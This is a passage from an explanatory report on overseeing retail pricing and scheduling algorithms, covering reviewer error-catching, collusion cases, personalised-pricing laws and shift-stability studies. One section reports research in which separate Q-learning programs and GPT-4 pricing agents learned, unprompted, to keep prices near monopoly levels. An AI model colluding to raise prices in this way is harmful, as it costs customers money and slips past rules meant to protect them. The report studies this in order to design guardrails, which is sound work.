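In the earlier example with 1% errors, suppose the firm plants errors in another 5% of the outputs and pays the reviewer $20 for each planted error she corrects. Since she can't tell which errors the firm planted, she has to check every output to find them. Each check earns her $1 on average, however reliable the software is. The bonuses for 100 outputs come to $100 instead of $10,000. The firm should pay only if she says what is wrong and gives the right answer, because otherwise she could reject everything and collect every bonus.

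Yin and colleagues tested the method in simulations where reviewers behave as the theory assumes. They suggest two sources of planted errors. The firm can alter correct outputs, which is easy in large numbers but may look artificial, or reuse the software's own past mistakes, which are realistic but limited in supply. Mixing the two makes the planted cases harder to recognise.

The invented chain must prevent planted errors from taking effect. If a reviewer approves a planted pricing error, the system should remove it before the price reaches the shelf. For shifts, the chain should test reviewers on copies of old rotas so that no worker receives a false cancellation. The chain should also tell reviewers that it plants errors, because the incentive works only if they know.

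Suppose the chain plants 40 errors among the week's 1,500 reviewed price changes, which adds 80 minutes of work, and the reviewer catches 12. Her catch rate is 30%. With *r* for the catch rate, *n* for the number of planted errors and *z* = 1.96, Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval for the true rate:

**[*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)**

The result is roughly 18% to 45%. This range is wide, but it excludes the 50% that the chain assumed when it chose which price changes to review. At an error rate of 8%, a reviewer who catches 30% of errors prevents €0.96 of loss per case, while the review costs €1.46, including the loss from good prices she makes worse. At this catch rate, review pays for itself only if more than about 12% of the prices are wrong.

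The chain can respond by sending her only riskier cases or by improving the review. Suppose it puts the supplier's invoice on the screen, and in the next test she catches 24 of 40. The improvement of 30 percentage points is 2.8 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck. She now prevents €1.92 of loss per case, which is again more than the review costs. But if reading the invoice takes another two minutes, the cost rises to €2.46 per case, more than the loss she prevents.

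Planted errors test a reviewer only on the kinds of error that someone thought to plant, so the chain should add a new kind whenever the random sample or a customer complaint reveals one. It should also count how often she rejects good prices, because she may reject too many for fear of missing a planted error.

The tests can double as training. In the model in *The Institutional Window*, people gain skill when they work through a case that the AI got wrong and lose it when they leave the work to the AI. To keep their skill, they must actively work through at least this share of cases:

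***h* = γ / (φπ + γ)**

Suppose reviewers gain ten times as much skill from a case where the AI fails as they lose by leaving a case to it. To maintain their skill, they must work through 50% of cases when the AI fails 10% of the time, and 91% when it fails 1% of the time. More reliable software thus wears down the skill that reviewers need when it fails. If reviewers learn as much from planted errors as from real ones, planting errors in another 5% of cases reduces the required share from 91% to about 63%. The chain has to show reviewers the errors they missed for this to work.

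### The case against relying on review

According to Crootof and colleagues, more than forty government policies in the United States require people to oversee or take part in algorithmic decisions. Ben Green, who ran the release and loan experiments with Chen, argues that such requirements often make faulty algorithms look legitimate without fixing them. He would move the duty of oversight from the individual reviewer to the institution that uses the algorithm.

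Michigan used a system called MIDAS to detect fraud in unemployment benefits. It accused people automatically and sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them didn't check. If they didn't reply, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit later found that 93% of these automatic accusations were wrong, as were 44% of those that a person had reviewed. After a class action, the state promised to involve a person in every finding of fraud. Review may have halved the error rate, although the two groups of cases may have differed. Even so, a system this inaccurate should not have been accusing anyone.

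Green and Chen found similar results in their experiments. They tried several ways of presenting the model's predictions, and none taught people when to rely on the model.

A firm can measure how many errors a review catches and improve it. The invented chain's reviewer doubled her catch rate once she could see the invoice. Green and Chen did not test experienced staff. Measurement also makes false reassurance less likely, because a manager who knows that the review misses 70% of errors can't rely on it to catch them.

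That rebuts the claim that review never works, but it doesn't address Green's point about the institution. A catch rate measures how well the reviewer finds errors, and someone senior still has to decide whether the software is good enough to use with that reviewer. Suppose 10% of the chain's proposed shift cancellations are wrong and a test shows that store managers catch 30% of those errors. Seven of every 100 proposals would still end in a wrongful cancellation. If that is too many, and no redesign of the review brings the number down, the chain should stop the software from proposing cancellations until it makes fewer mistakes.

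## Limiting what a pricing algorithm may do to customers

A pricing algorithm can harm customers even when its data are right, its forecast is accurate and its prices are profitable. It can keep prices high alongside rivals' algorithms, charge a customer more based on information about her, or raise the price of something people urgently need. Reviewers can miss these harms because they look for errors, such as a price based on the wrong cost. Better forecasting doesn't prevent these harms and may make them worse, because the algorithm finds the most profitable price sooner.

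### Landlords who share a pricing tool

RealPage, an American company, sells software that recommends rents. Landlords gave it data that competitors don't normally see, such as the rents in signed leases, and the software used data from competing buildings in its recommendations. The news organisation ProPublica reported on this in 2022, and the U.S. Department of Justice later sued. *How States Are Taking on Algorithmic Pricing* (Morgan, 2026) cites an estimate by the Biden administration's Council of Economic Advisers that such coordination cost renters an average of $70 a month.

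The two invented firms from the section on testing show how sharing can raise prices. Each sells 120 − 20*p* + 10*p′* units a week, where *p* is its own price and *p′* its rival's, and costs are zero. If each firm chooses the price that is best for itself, both end up charging €4.00 and each takes in €320 a week. At €6.00, each would take in €360, but either could earn €405 by cutting its price to €4.50. A firm that can't see what its rival really charges has to worry about such a cut. A tool that recommends €6.00 to both firms, and uses their records to check that both follow, removes much of that worry.

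RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. Under the terms the department announced, the software may no longer use competitors' non-public data when it recommends a rent. RealPage may train the software on such data only once the data are at least 12 months old, and the software may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned the rents of competing landlords, stop surveying landlords for confidential information, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

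Other cases continue. In July, a judge ruled that five attorneys general could seek fines and injunctions against RealPage and landlords, but not damages for residents, because the companies had already settled with private plaintiffs (Koenig, 2026, *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*).

### Separate algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Rivals may not need to share a tool at all. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated firms that each set prices with Q-learning, a method by which a program learns from trial and error what each action is worth. The program keeps a table of values *Q(s, p)*, its estimate of what it will earn in the long run by charging *p* when the last round's prices were *s*. After each round, it updates the entry it used:

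***Q(s, p)* ← (1 − η) × *Q(s, p)* + η × [π + δ × max *Q(s′, ·)*]**

Here π is the profit from the round, *s′* is the new set of prices, η is the speed of learning and δ is the weight on future profit. The last term is the highest value in the table for the new situation, and it lets the program learn that a price cut can raise profit now but reduce it later. At first, the programs try prices mostly at random. Later they settle on the prices with the highest values.

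With two firms, average profits ended up about 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Nobody had told the programs to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and both prices climbed back over the next several rounds. In the example with the two invented firms, undercutting gains €45 in the first week but then loses €80 over two weeks at €4.00, so a program that has learned this pattern won't undercut.

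The simulated market was much simpler than a real one. Demand was stable, and the programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. A shop that changes its prices once a day would need more than 1,300 years to complete 500,000 rounds. It could train the software in a simulation first, but its rival's real algorithm might behave differently from the simulated one. The profit gain fell from 85% with two firms to 64% with three and 56% with four.

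Economists also disagree about why the prices were high. *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (Abada and Lambin, 2023) suggests that such programs may stop exploring before they discover that undercutting is profitable. If so, better algorithms might compete harder, but customers would pay too much in the meantime, whatever the cause.

Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave each simulated firm a copy of GPT-4, a 2023 model, which saw past prices and profits and kept notes on its plans. Prices rose above the competitive level within 300 rounds. The researchers tested two sets of instructions, neither of which mentioned collusion. Prices were higher, and the models' notes showed more concern about starting a price war, when the instructions stressed long-run profit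 than when they also mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. A shop manager could easily choose between two such wordings without realising that the choice affects prices.

A rule against algorithms that punish rivals' price cuts would not be enough to prevent near-monopoly prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proved that such prices can arise without punishment when one firm adopts a standard learning algorithm and its rival then picks the strategy that earns the most against it. Each firm pursues only its own revenue.

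The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found that margins rose after stations adopted pricing software, but only at stations with competitors nearby. In markets with just two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted it. The researchers inferred which stations used the software from sudden changes in their pricing, and couldn't see how the algorithms worked. We would expect this pattern if the software weakened competition, but it doesn't prove that the algorithms learned to punish each other.

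By contrast, the laboratory experiment in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* found lower prices when people could hand pricing to an algorithm, or receive recommendations they could override, than when they set prices themselves. The research shows that independent algorithms can raise prices, but not how often they do. A firm therefore has reason to watch its margins, but not enough to assume that its software is colluding.

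### What the Instacart test showed

Different customers saw different prices for the same product on Instacart, an American grocery platform. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports investigated this in September 2025 with the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative and the non-profit news outlet More Perfect Union. They ran five tests, one for each of three Safeway and two Target stores. In each test, volunteers put the same 18 to 20 items into their online carts at the same time and sent in screenshots of the prices without buying anything. Of the 437 volunteers, 193 sent usable records.

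Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports that 74% of the items tested had more than one price, and some had five. Among those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and at most 23%. A box of corn flakes at a Safeway in Washington cost $2.99, $3.49 or $3.69, depending on the shopper. Totals for identical baskets differed by about 7% on average.

The investigators applied that 7% to Instacart's estimate of a family's yearly grocery spending and got a possible difference of about $1,200 a year. WHYY's *New Jersey Gov. Sherrill signs the Fair Price Protection Act* reports that the governor cited this figure as what a family could overpay. But the figure compares a family that always gets the most expensive basket with one that always gets the cheapest. If Instacart assigned prices at random, most families would get a mix of higher and lower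 prices.

Accounts differ on whether Instacart used personal data to set prices. Morgan writes that the prices depended on shoppers' habits and browsing history, but the investigators' report doesn't show this. They compared prices by age, race, gender, income and how often people used Instacart, and found only small differences, none statistically meaningful. They did not collect shopping histories in the Safeway tests.

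The result fits what Instacart told Gizmodo, that the tests were "completely randomized" and never based on personal characteristics. It doesn't prove the claim, because a test of this size could miss a small effect. If basket prices vary with a standard deviation of 3%, the difference between the average prices for two groups of 96 people has a standard error of 3% × √(2/96), or 0.43 percentage points, so the test could miss a true difference of 1%.

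Gardner and Gedye's slides for a United Nations working group, *Same Cart Different Price* (2026), point out that patents held by Instacart and Eversight, the pricing company Instacart bought in 2022, describe grouping customers by income, age and purchase history. Instacart replied that the patents use broad language to keep its options open. The patents show what the company considered doing, but not what it did in these tests. The slides also stress that 92% of shoppers saw a price above the lowest. This figure doesn't by itself show discrimination, because if a store sorted customers at random into five equal groups with different prices, 80% would see a price above the lowest.

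On 22 December 2025, two weeks after the report came out, Instacart ended the retailers' price tests, though it still lets retailers and brands test discounts and promotions. According to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*, New York's attorney general then asked the company for more information. She said Instacart had hidden its pricing disclosure behind fine print.

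A firm can still test prices at random, but Instacart's experience suggests varying them between stores or weeks, as the invented grocery chain does, so that customers in the same shop at the same time pay the same price.

Smalley (2026) acknowledges in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* that there is still limited public evidence of firms using personal data to raise prices. She cites the New York City Council's claim that a ride-hailing app charged people more when their phone batteries were low. The claim probably goes back to a 2016 interview with Keith Chen, then an economist at Uber, who said that riders with low batteries were more willing to accept high fares. He also said that Uber did not use this information to set prices, which means that only the company's own decision kept a profitable input out of its fares.

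### Fares during the Sydney siege

On 15 December 2014, a gunman took hostages in a café in central Sydney. As people hurried to leave the area, Uber's software raised prices to up to four times the usual fare. Uber at first defended this as a way to bring in more drivers. After an outcry, it made rides out of the centre free and refunded people who had paid the higher fares. It later apologised for not stopping the increases at once.

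The software had measured demand correctly, but its objective did not account for why people wanted to leave, and nobody had given it a rule for emergencies. On an ordinary Friday night, a higher fare can attract drivers and leave cars for the people most willing to pay. During a siege, it is a bad idea to draw drivers towards the danger, and a rider's willingness to pay depends on her savings as well as how urgently she needs to leave.

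Five months earlier, Uber had agreed with New York's attorney general on a suitable limit, a cap on fares during emergencies. The cap was the highest price from the previous 60 days, excluding the three days with the highest prices. Software can apply such a rule within seconds, whereas in Sydney people had to notice the problem and agree on what to do.

### When flexible prices help buyers

A ban on all flexible prices would hurt some customers. Evening markdowns on bread, for example, are a form of dynamic pricing that gives shoppers cheaper bread and reduces waste. Personalised prices can also help people who would not buy at the usual price.

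Suppose one of the invented chain's stores sells a lunch that costs it €2.00. Each day, 100 office workers would pay up to €6.00 and 100 students up to €3.50. If the store must charge everyone the same, it makes a daily profit of €400 at €6.00 or €300 at €3.50, so it chooses €6.00 and the students don't buy lunch. If it can charge students €3.50 and office workers €6.00, it makes €550, the students get lunch and nobody pays more than before.

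With 300 students, the best single price becomes €3.50, which earns the store €600. With separate prices, the store earns €850, but the office workers pay €2.50 more than they would under the single price. Whether personalised pricing helps a group therefore depends on the single price the store would otherwise charge.

In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2023) measured the effects of personalised pricing at ZipRecruiter, an American recruitment website whose customers are businesses. Compared with the most profitable single price, personalised prices benefited more than 60% of customers but left customers as a whole worse off. That single price raised profit by 55% over what ZipRecruiter had been charging, and personalisation added another 19%.

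ZipRecruiter's profits rose 84% in two steps, but most of the gain came from charging everyone a better-chosen price, which would remain legal under a New York bill against personalised pricing. In *Governor Hochul*, an opinion article in the Bronx Times, the bill's sponsors cite the 84% rise and credit it to customer data.

### What the law allows in December 2026

American states have written most of the new rules. The table shows the main ones, based largely on the summary in the National Law Review.

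| Law | Status | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| California, AB 325 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Tools that two or more firms use and that draw on competitor data, if firms use them in an agreement to restrain trade or someone coerces a firm to adopt their prices |
| Connecticut, rents | In force since 1 January 2026 | Rent-setting software that uses competitors' non-public data |
| Connecticut, retail | From 1 July 2027 | Prices that retailers and delivery services customise with personal data; many other online sellers must disclose them |
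| Maryland | In force since 1 October 2026 | Using personal data to charge a particular customer more for untaxed food, at large food shops and delivery services |
| New Jersey, groceries | Signed in July 2026 | Using personal data to set grocery prices |
| New Jersey, rents | From 1 July 2027 | Rent-setting tools that use competitors' non-public data |
| New York State, disclosure | In force since 10 November 2025 | Personalised prices without a notice |
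| New York State, One Fair Price Act | Passed in June 2026; unsigned on 24 November | Prices that an algorithm sets wholly or partly with personal data |
| New York City, Int. 891-A | Council passed it on 12 November 2026 | Much the same as the state bill |

These laws use confusing terms. Maryland's act restricts "dynamic pricing" but defines it as setting a price for a specific consumer using their personal data, which most people would call personalised pricing. An evening markdown that is the same for everyone doesn't meet that definition.

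New York's disclosure law requires sellers to state "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". The One Fair Price Act would replace this notice with a ban. Despite its headline, International Business Times UK's *New York Just Banned Shops From Charging You More* (2026) reports that the bill is not yet law and that Governor Kathy Hochul has until the end of 2026 to act on it. Smalley reports that supporters fear she will sign only a weaker version.

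Retailers object that the bill would end useful discounts. WXXI News' *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive* (2026) quotes the head of a grocers' association as saying that members would stop offering loyalty programmes. The attorney general's office, which would enforce the law, replied that most programmes could continue. The bill would still allow coupons based on what a family often buys, but not a discount meant to get a shopper to buy an item already in their cart. Fines would reach $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for later ones.

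New York City's bill to ban surveillance pricing passed by 44 votes to 5. Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing* reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who supports the bill, had 30 days to sign or veto it, and that it would become law if he did neither. It would take effect a year later, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *New York City Passes Personalized Pricing Law* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that each affected customer or transaction can count as a separate violation. Customers could also ask a business what personal data it considered in setting a price, and how, even if the price was a lawful discount.

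Sources disagree about the penalties in New Jersey's grocery law. WHYY reports fines of $10,000 for a first offence and $20,000 for later ones. A legal analysis on Mondaq gives a maximum of $50,000 per violation and adds that customers can sue for triple damages.

On 14 April 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, seeking comments mainly on fees in online food and grocery delivery, but also on whether platforms tell customers about personalised prices. The notice itself forbids nothing. In October, the FTC ordered nine companies, including Uber, Walmart and Target, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay. In the EU, the Consumer Rights Directive already requires online sellers to tell customers when they have personalised a price by automated means.

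Courts may still narrow the state laws. In September 2026, a federal judge temporarily stopped New York from enforcing part of another law against landlords who follow rent software's recommendations. Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York’s Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026) explains that the provision covered public as well as non-public data, so it would have applied to a consultant who looked up advertised rents. The judge treated the recommendations as commercial speech, which the First Amendment protects to some extent. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (2026) argues that the same reasoning could threaten laws on personalised prices, though the judge called her decision a "close call". New York has asked her to reconsider. New Jersey's rent law may be safer because it applies only to non-public data.

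Most of these laws depend on what data went into a price, so a manager's approval doesn't make the price lawful. The New York bills cover prices that an algorithm sets "completely or partly", which would include a price that a manager approved. Connecticut's law on rents covers software that only advises a landlord. If software recommends charging a shopper more because her phone shows that she is far from any other shop, the price is still a violation after a manager approves it, and the manager is now on record as having approved it.

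A manager's independence matters more under general antitrust law, where the question is often whether firms agreed to fix prices. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a federal appeals court held in August 2025 that competitors don't collude merely by using the same vendor. In New Jersey's case against RealPage, a judge let the claims against most of the landlords go ahead because the state alleged that they had largely handed their pricing decisions to the company. *RealPage And Most Landlords Must Face NJ's Antitrust Claims* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the complaint described all but one of the landlords this way. A landlord who really sets her own rents therefore has a better defence against a price-fixing charge, though she could still break a law on what data she may use.

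Laws on data don't cover every pricing problem. Two algorithms may break none of these laws if they learn to keep prices high using only public prices, and raising prices sharply for everyone in an emergency uses no personal data. Some American states limit emergency price rises with separate price-gouging laws, but the hypothetical chain still needs its own limits.

### Guardrails for the invented chain

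The chain should start with the data, because software can't use what it never receives.

| Data | Rule for setting prices |
|---|---|
| The chain's own costs, stock and total sales | Allowed |
| Prices that competitors publish | Allowed, but only to lower a price |
| Competitors' non-public prices, sales or stock | Banned, even if a vendor has combined them with public data |
| A shopper's location, device, browsing history, income or inferred traits | Banned |
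| A loyalty member's past purchases | Allowed only for discounts with published terms; never combined with other personal data |

The rule on loyalty data follows New York City's bill. Fox Rothschild's *NYC Surveillance Pricing Ban* (2026) explains that a shop could base a discount on a customer's purchases, but the only other personal data it could combine with them is her enrolment in the loyalty programme. Discounts for groups such as veterans would have to rely on what customers say about themselves, not on what the shop infers. The invented store could therefore offer its cheaper lunch to customers who show a student card, but it could not use browsing history to infer who is a student.

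The chain can test whether the ban works by asking the software for the price of one product, in one store at one moment, 1,000 times, changing only the customer record. Before any published discount, all 1,000 prices should be identical. The test should also cover the "original" price shown next to a discount. On Instacart, everyone paid $3.99 for a packet of crackers, but the crossed-out price was $5.93, $5.99 or $6.69, so the discount looked bigger to some shoppers than to others.

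If the software may use competitors' prices only to lower a price, it cannot follow a rival's price increase. But this rule can discourage price cuts. If both invented firms charge €6.00 and each immediately matches the other's cuts, a firm that drops to €5.00 gains no customers from its rival. Each firm then takes in €350 instead of €360, so neither has a reason to cut.

The chain therefore also needs a price ceiling that doesn't depend on competitors, such as 2.5 times the unit cost. A jar of pasta sauce that costs the chain €1.20 could then sell for at most €3.00. The ceiling limits what customers pay even if no one can prove why prices rose.

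The existing 10% limit on weekly price rises controls how fast a price can rise, but not how far. Thirteen weekly rises of 10% would take the sauce from €2.50 to €8.63. The chain could add a limit of 15% a quarter, which would stop the price at about €2.87 unless the cost of the sauce had risen. Price cuts need no such limit, since Zalando's limit on them seems to have prevented worthwhile discounts.

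In an emergency, the chain can use Uber's New York formula to cap the prices of water, infant formula, medicines and batteries. Suppose a bottle of water cost €1.20 on the three hottest of the last 60 days, €0.90 on ten others and €0.80 on the rest. The cap would be €0.90, the highest price once the three most expensive days are excluded. It should take effect automatically when the authorities declare an emergency or when sales of these goods triple within an hour, because waiting for a manager could take too long. The chain can then limit each customer to two packs to make the stock last longer without raising the price.

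Prices can also differ between groups of customers even if the software has no data on individuals. If people in poorer areas have fewer shops to choose from, they may react less to price rises, and the optimiser will set higher prices there. The chain can check for this by comparing the price of a basket of staples in the 25 stores in its poorest areas with the price in its other 25. Suppose the basket averages €206 in the poorest areas and €200 elsewhere, with a standard deviation of €8 between stores in each group. The standard error of the difference is €8 × √(2/25), or €2.26, so the gap is about 2.7 standard errors and unlikely to be due to chance.

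Higher rents or delivery costs might explain why staples cost more in some stores. If they don't, the chain should charge the same price for staples in every store, even though the model correctly predicts that it could charge more in some of them. To compare prices with local incomes, the chain needs only public figures on each area's income, which it should keep out of the pricing software.

When a price is higher than a guardrail allows, the chain should refund the difference without waiting for complaints. If a fault lets the sauce sell for €3.00 when the limit is €2.75, and customers buy 1,000 jars before anyone notices, the refund comes to €250. The chain can pay it to the card or loyalty account that each customer used. For cash sales, it can post a notice in the store, accept receipts, and use any unclaimed money to lower the price of the sauce the following week. Refunds also record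 overcharging as a cost in the chain's accounts, where the people who set the budget for checks will see it.

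## Limiting what a scheduling algorithm may do to workers

Scheduling software saves a shop money by matching paid hours to the number of customers. If it follows demand closely, it also moves the cost of a slow day from the shop to its staff. A more accurate forecast makes this easier.

### Who pays for a slow day

Suppose a grocery chain's software predicts rain on Tuesday and cancels a cashier's eight-hour shift, which pays €15 an hour. The chain saves €120 in wages that the cashier would have earned.

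The chain could bear that loss more easily than the cashier can. If the staff hours each store needs vary from week to week with a standard deviation of 10%, and the stores vary independently, the total for all 50 stores has a standard deviation of only 10% / √50, or 1.4%. The cashier works in one store, so she can't offset a slow week there with a busy one elsewhere. Her hours may also fall by a larger percentage than the store's. If full-time staff on fixed hours do half the store's work, a 10% drop in the hours the store needs cuts the part-timers' hours by 20%.

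Software can follow demand in other ways too. It can publish rotas late, because a forecast for three days ahead is better than one for two weeks ahead. It can put workers on call, so they keep an evening free and may earn nothing if they aren't called. It can split a shift around the quiet hours, which might mean six hours' pay for a day that starts at eleven and ends at eight. It can also schedule a "clopening", in which the same person closes the store at night and opens it the next morning. Angelica Belmont, a CVS worker interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. law aims to make retail workers’ schedules more predictable* (2024), often closed her store at ten at night and opened it at six the next morning.

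### What unstable hours do to workers

The Shift Project, led by researchers at Harvard and the University of California, Berkeley, surveys hourly workers in shops, restaurants, hotels and warehouses. *How Well is Fair Workweek Working?* (Schneider and Harknett, 2026) reports its results for 2023 to 2025. About 59% of workers regularly got less than two weeks' notice of their schedules. In the month before they were surveyed, 63% had the time of a shift changed, 42% worked a closing shift followed by an opening shift the next day, 26% were on call and 15% had a shift cancelled.

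The project recruits workers through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and people with a grievance may be more likely to answer. But *The Economic Incidence of Schedule Unpredictability in Hourly Work* (Farkas, 2025) also found unpredictable schedules to be widespread, using employers' records on nearly 1 million employees of small shops, cafés and restaurants.

Hourly workers' pay changes when their hours do. Williams, Lambert and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales*, cite a representative American survey in which 80% of hourly workers said their weekly hours fluctuated, on average by 38% of their usual hours. For someone who usually works 25 hours a week at €15 an hour, a change of that size alters weekly pay by about €140. Only 17% of hourly workers decided for themselves how many hours they worked.

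Workers with unstable schedules also report worse health. Soon, a software vendor, says in *Does better scheduling actually pay?* that an earlier Shift Project study covered 27,792 hourly workers at 80 large firms. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *New research shows links between the quality of U.S. retail workers’ schedules* reports that workers who had a shift cancelled had a 65% chance of psychological distress, compared with 45% for those who hadn't. The researchers adjusted for differences in workers and jobs, but firms that cancel shifts may also treat their staff badly in ways the survey didn't measure.

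Seattle's law on work schedules offers a better test because it covered only some workers. Schneider and Harknett's review describes a study that compared covered workers there with workers in similar cities. The share of covered workers who slept well rose by 11 percentage points, and the share who suffered a material hardship fell by 10 points. Psychological distress did not clearly change.

The lack of a measured effect on distress doesn't refute the earlier finding. The law reduced the share of workers with a cancelled shift by 7 points, so even if each cancellation raised the risk of distress by 20 points, the overall change would be only 1.4 points, too small for most surveys to detect. The reported 10-point fall in hardship is harder to believe. Only 11 in 100 workers gained two weeks' notice, so nearly all of them would have had to escape hardship, unless the law's other provisions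 also helped. The size of the effect is also uncertain because the researchers had little data from before the law.

### The Gap experiment

The American clothing chain Gap let researchers test more stable schedules in 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago between November 2015 and August 2016. Williams and colleagues introduced the changes in 19 stores and kept nine as a comparison. They assigned 25 stores at random, and the other three had already tried the changes and kept them.

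Gap had already told all its American stores to publish rotas two weeks ahead and to stop using on-call shifts, so the experiment measured the effect of further changes. Managers gave shifts standard start and end times, tried to give each person the same shifts every week, and offered a core group of part-timers at least 20 hours. Workers could swap shifts through an app without asking a manager. Thirteen stores also got extra staff hours at times when the researchers found too few people on the shop floor.

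Gap's scheduling software kept producing schedules as before, and managers usually had to override some or all of them to make the changes. Schedules became only a little more stable.

| Measure | With the changes | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts that started or ended at least 15 minutes off schedule | 41% | 46% |
| Chance of working at the same time of day from shift to shift, best quarter | 66% | 62% |
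| Part-timers who could easily anticipate their weekly hours | 71% | 63% |
| Average hours worked per week, best quarter | 18.3 | 19.9 |

The last row shows that stability didn't give most workers more hours, although about half the part-timers wanted them. The 77 workers in the core group did get more, going from an average of 21 hours a week to 26.

The 2018 report put the rise in median sales at 7%. The later peer-reviewed paper, *Doing Well by Doing Good*, puts it at 3.3% and reports that labour hours fell by 1.8%, so productivity rose by 5.1%. The paper's estimates are more reliable because they compare all the stores assigned to the changes with all the others, regardless of how fully managers carried the changes out.

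According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity*, staff with better schedules turned more visitors into buyers and sold them more expensive items. A person who worked every Tuesday knew which promotions ran that day and put up the signs without being told. Workers who knew their hours could also plan childcare and buses, so fewer arrived late and the stores paid for fewer extra hours to cover gaps. The 2018 report adds that more of the experienced staff stayed, though overall turnover did not change.

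Some of the sales gain may have come from the extra staff hours rather than from more stable schedules. The extra hours cost Gap only about $31,200 in total, about $70 a week for each store that received them, but the researchers had put them where they would increase sales the most. The trial also covered only one company, whose managers had volunteered. And since the comparison stores gave two weeks' notice too, the results don't show that notice itself is profitable.

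Customers caused less of the instability than retailers assume. Changes in the number of visitors explained only 30% of the variation in weekly staff hours. Managers blamed much of the rest on head office, which changed promotions late, sent inaccurate information about deliveries, and arranged visits by executives. One manager had four days' notice of such a visit and added 100 to 150 staff hours to prepare.

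### When stability pays

A trial at an American women's clothing chain changed only how far ahead stores posted their rotas. Some stores posted four weeks of rotas at the start of each month, while the others posted one week at a time. Workers in the two groups found their schedules equally predictable, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *How corporate headquarters could support store managers in providing predictable work schedules*. Managers kept changing the posted rotas when head office announced a sale or a delivery at short notice, and workers still saw their shifts for the first days of each month only shortly beforehand.

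The largest study of scheduling and staff turnover covers 280 million shifts worked by 1.3 million people at 20 American retail chains (Apaolaza, Gallino and Kwon, 2025 working paper; summarised in Gallino and Apaolaza, 2026, *The Solution to Service-Worker Churn*). Chains that gave two to three weeks' notice lost about 5% of their staff each month, while those that gave less than a week lost 7% to 8%. If those rates stay constant, 54% of staff remain after a year in the first group and about 39% in the second.

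Notice did not explain everything. One chain with 12 days' notice lost less than 4% of its staff a month, while another with similar notice lost nearly twice as many. To find out what mattered at each chain, the researchers used LASSO, a statistical method that picks a few useful predictors from a long list. In its standard form, it chooses the weights β on the 166 scheduling variables to minimise

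**prediction error + λ × (|β₁| + |β₂| + … + |β₁₆₆|)**

The second term penalises every weight, so a variable that adds little to the prediction gets a weight of zero. A larger λ leaves fewer variables in the model.

In grocery and convenience stores, tiredness and short rests between shifts predicted which workers left. In fashion and cosmetics, where staff depend on commission and regular clients, fairness and consistency mattered more. At two chains, scheduling had almost no effect on turnover.

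These are predictions, so they don't prove that longer rests would make people stay. LASSO can also drop an important variable if another nearly always occurs with it, as short rests do with clopenings. Gallino and Apaolaza therefore advise firms to try a change in a few stores first.

Whether stable schedules make a firm money depends on what unstable ones were costing it. A clothing shop can gain sales when experienced staff have time for customers. A supermarket cashier has less influence on what people buy, so the invented chain shouldn't count on a rise in sales like Gap's, but it may still save money by reducing lateness and recruitment. If a chain's staff leave mainly because of low pay, a more stable rota may save it very little.

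Workers can help find improvements that cost the firm nothing. Social Europe describes an OECD experiment in three German manufacturing firms, where workers, managers and works councils (elected staff bodies) discussed the design of new technology. Their designs were judged to improve the jobs while keeping the productivity gains, though this is weaker evidence than output measured after the firms had used them. But staff know things that a scheduler's data leave out. If the last bus passes one of the invented stores at 22:10, ending a shift at 22:00 instead of 22:15 could save a cashier an hour's walk.

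### What fair workweek laws have changed

Since 2015, nine American cities and counties and the state of Oregon have adopted fair workweek laws. Most require 14 days' notice of schedules and extra pay for late changes. The National Women's Law Center's *Schedules Can Work* (2026) points out that the laws still allow late changes but move some of the cost from workers to employers.

The Los Angeles law, in force since April 2023, applies to retailers with at least 300 employees worldwide. A store that moves a shift after the deadline owes the worker an hour's pay, and if it cancels the shift, it owes half the pay for the lost hours. The store needs a worker's written consent to schedule a shift that starts less than ten hours after her last one, and it must pay her time and a half for that shift. It owes nothing extra for a change the worker asked for or for a shift she volunteers to cover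 for an absent colleague.

*The Real Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Work Schedules* measured the laws' effects using records from seven retail chains. The share of shifts with less than 14 days' notice fell from 49.9% to 34.8%, and average notice rose by 1.31 days. Start times and weekly hours became no more consistent. The study found no evidence that the chains cut hours, hired fewer people, used more part-timers or shortened their opening hours.

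All seven chains used the same AI scheduling tool. In the study's appendix, Kwon and Raman report that none of the chains changed its algorithm, forecasts or planning horizon because of the law. The law's effects therefore came from managers, who edited rotas earlier or less often. Notice improved less for part-timers, either because stores rely on them to cover busy periods or because they are less able to refuse a "voluntary" change. The records don't show who asked for a change or whether the store paid for it.

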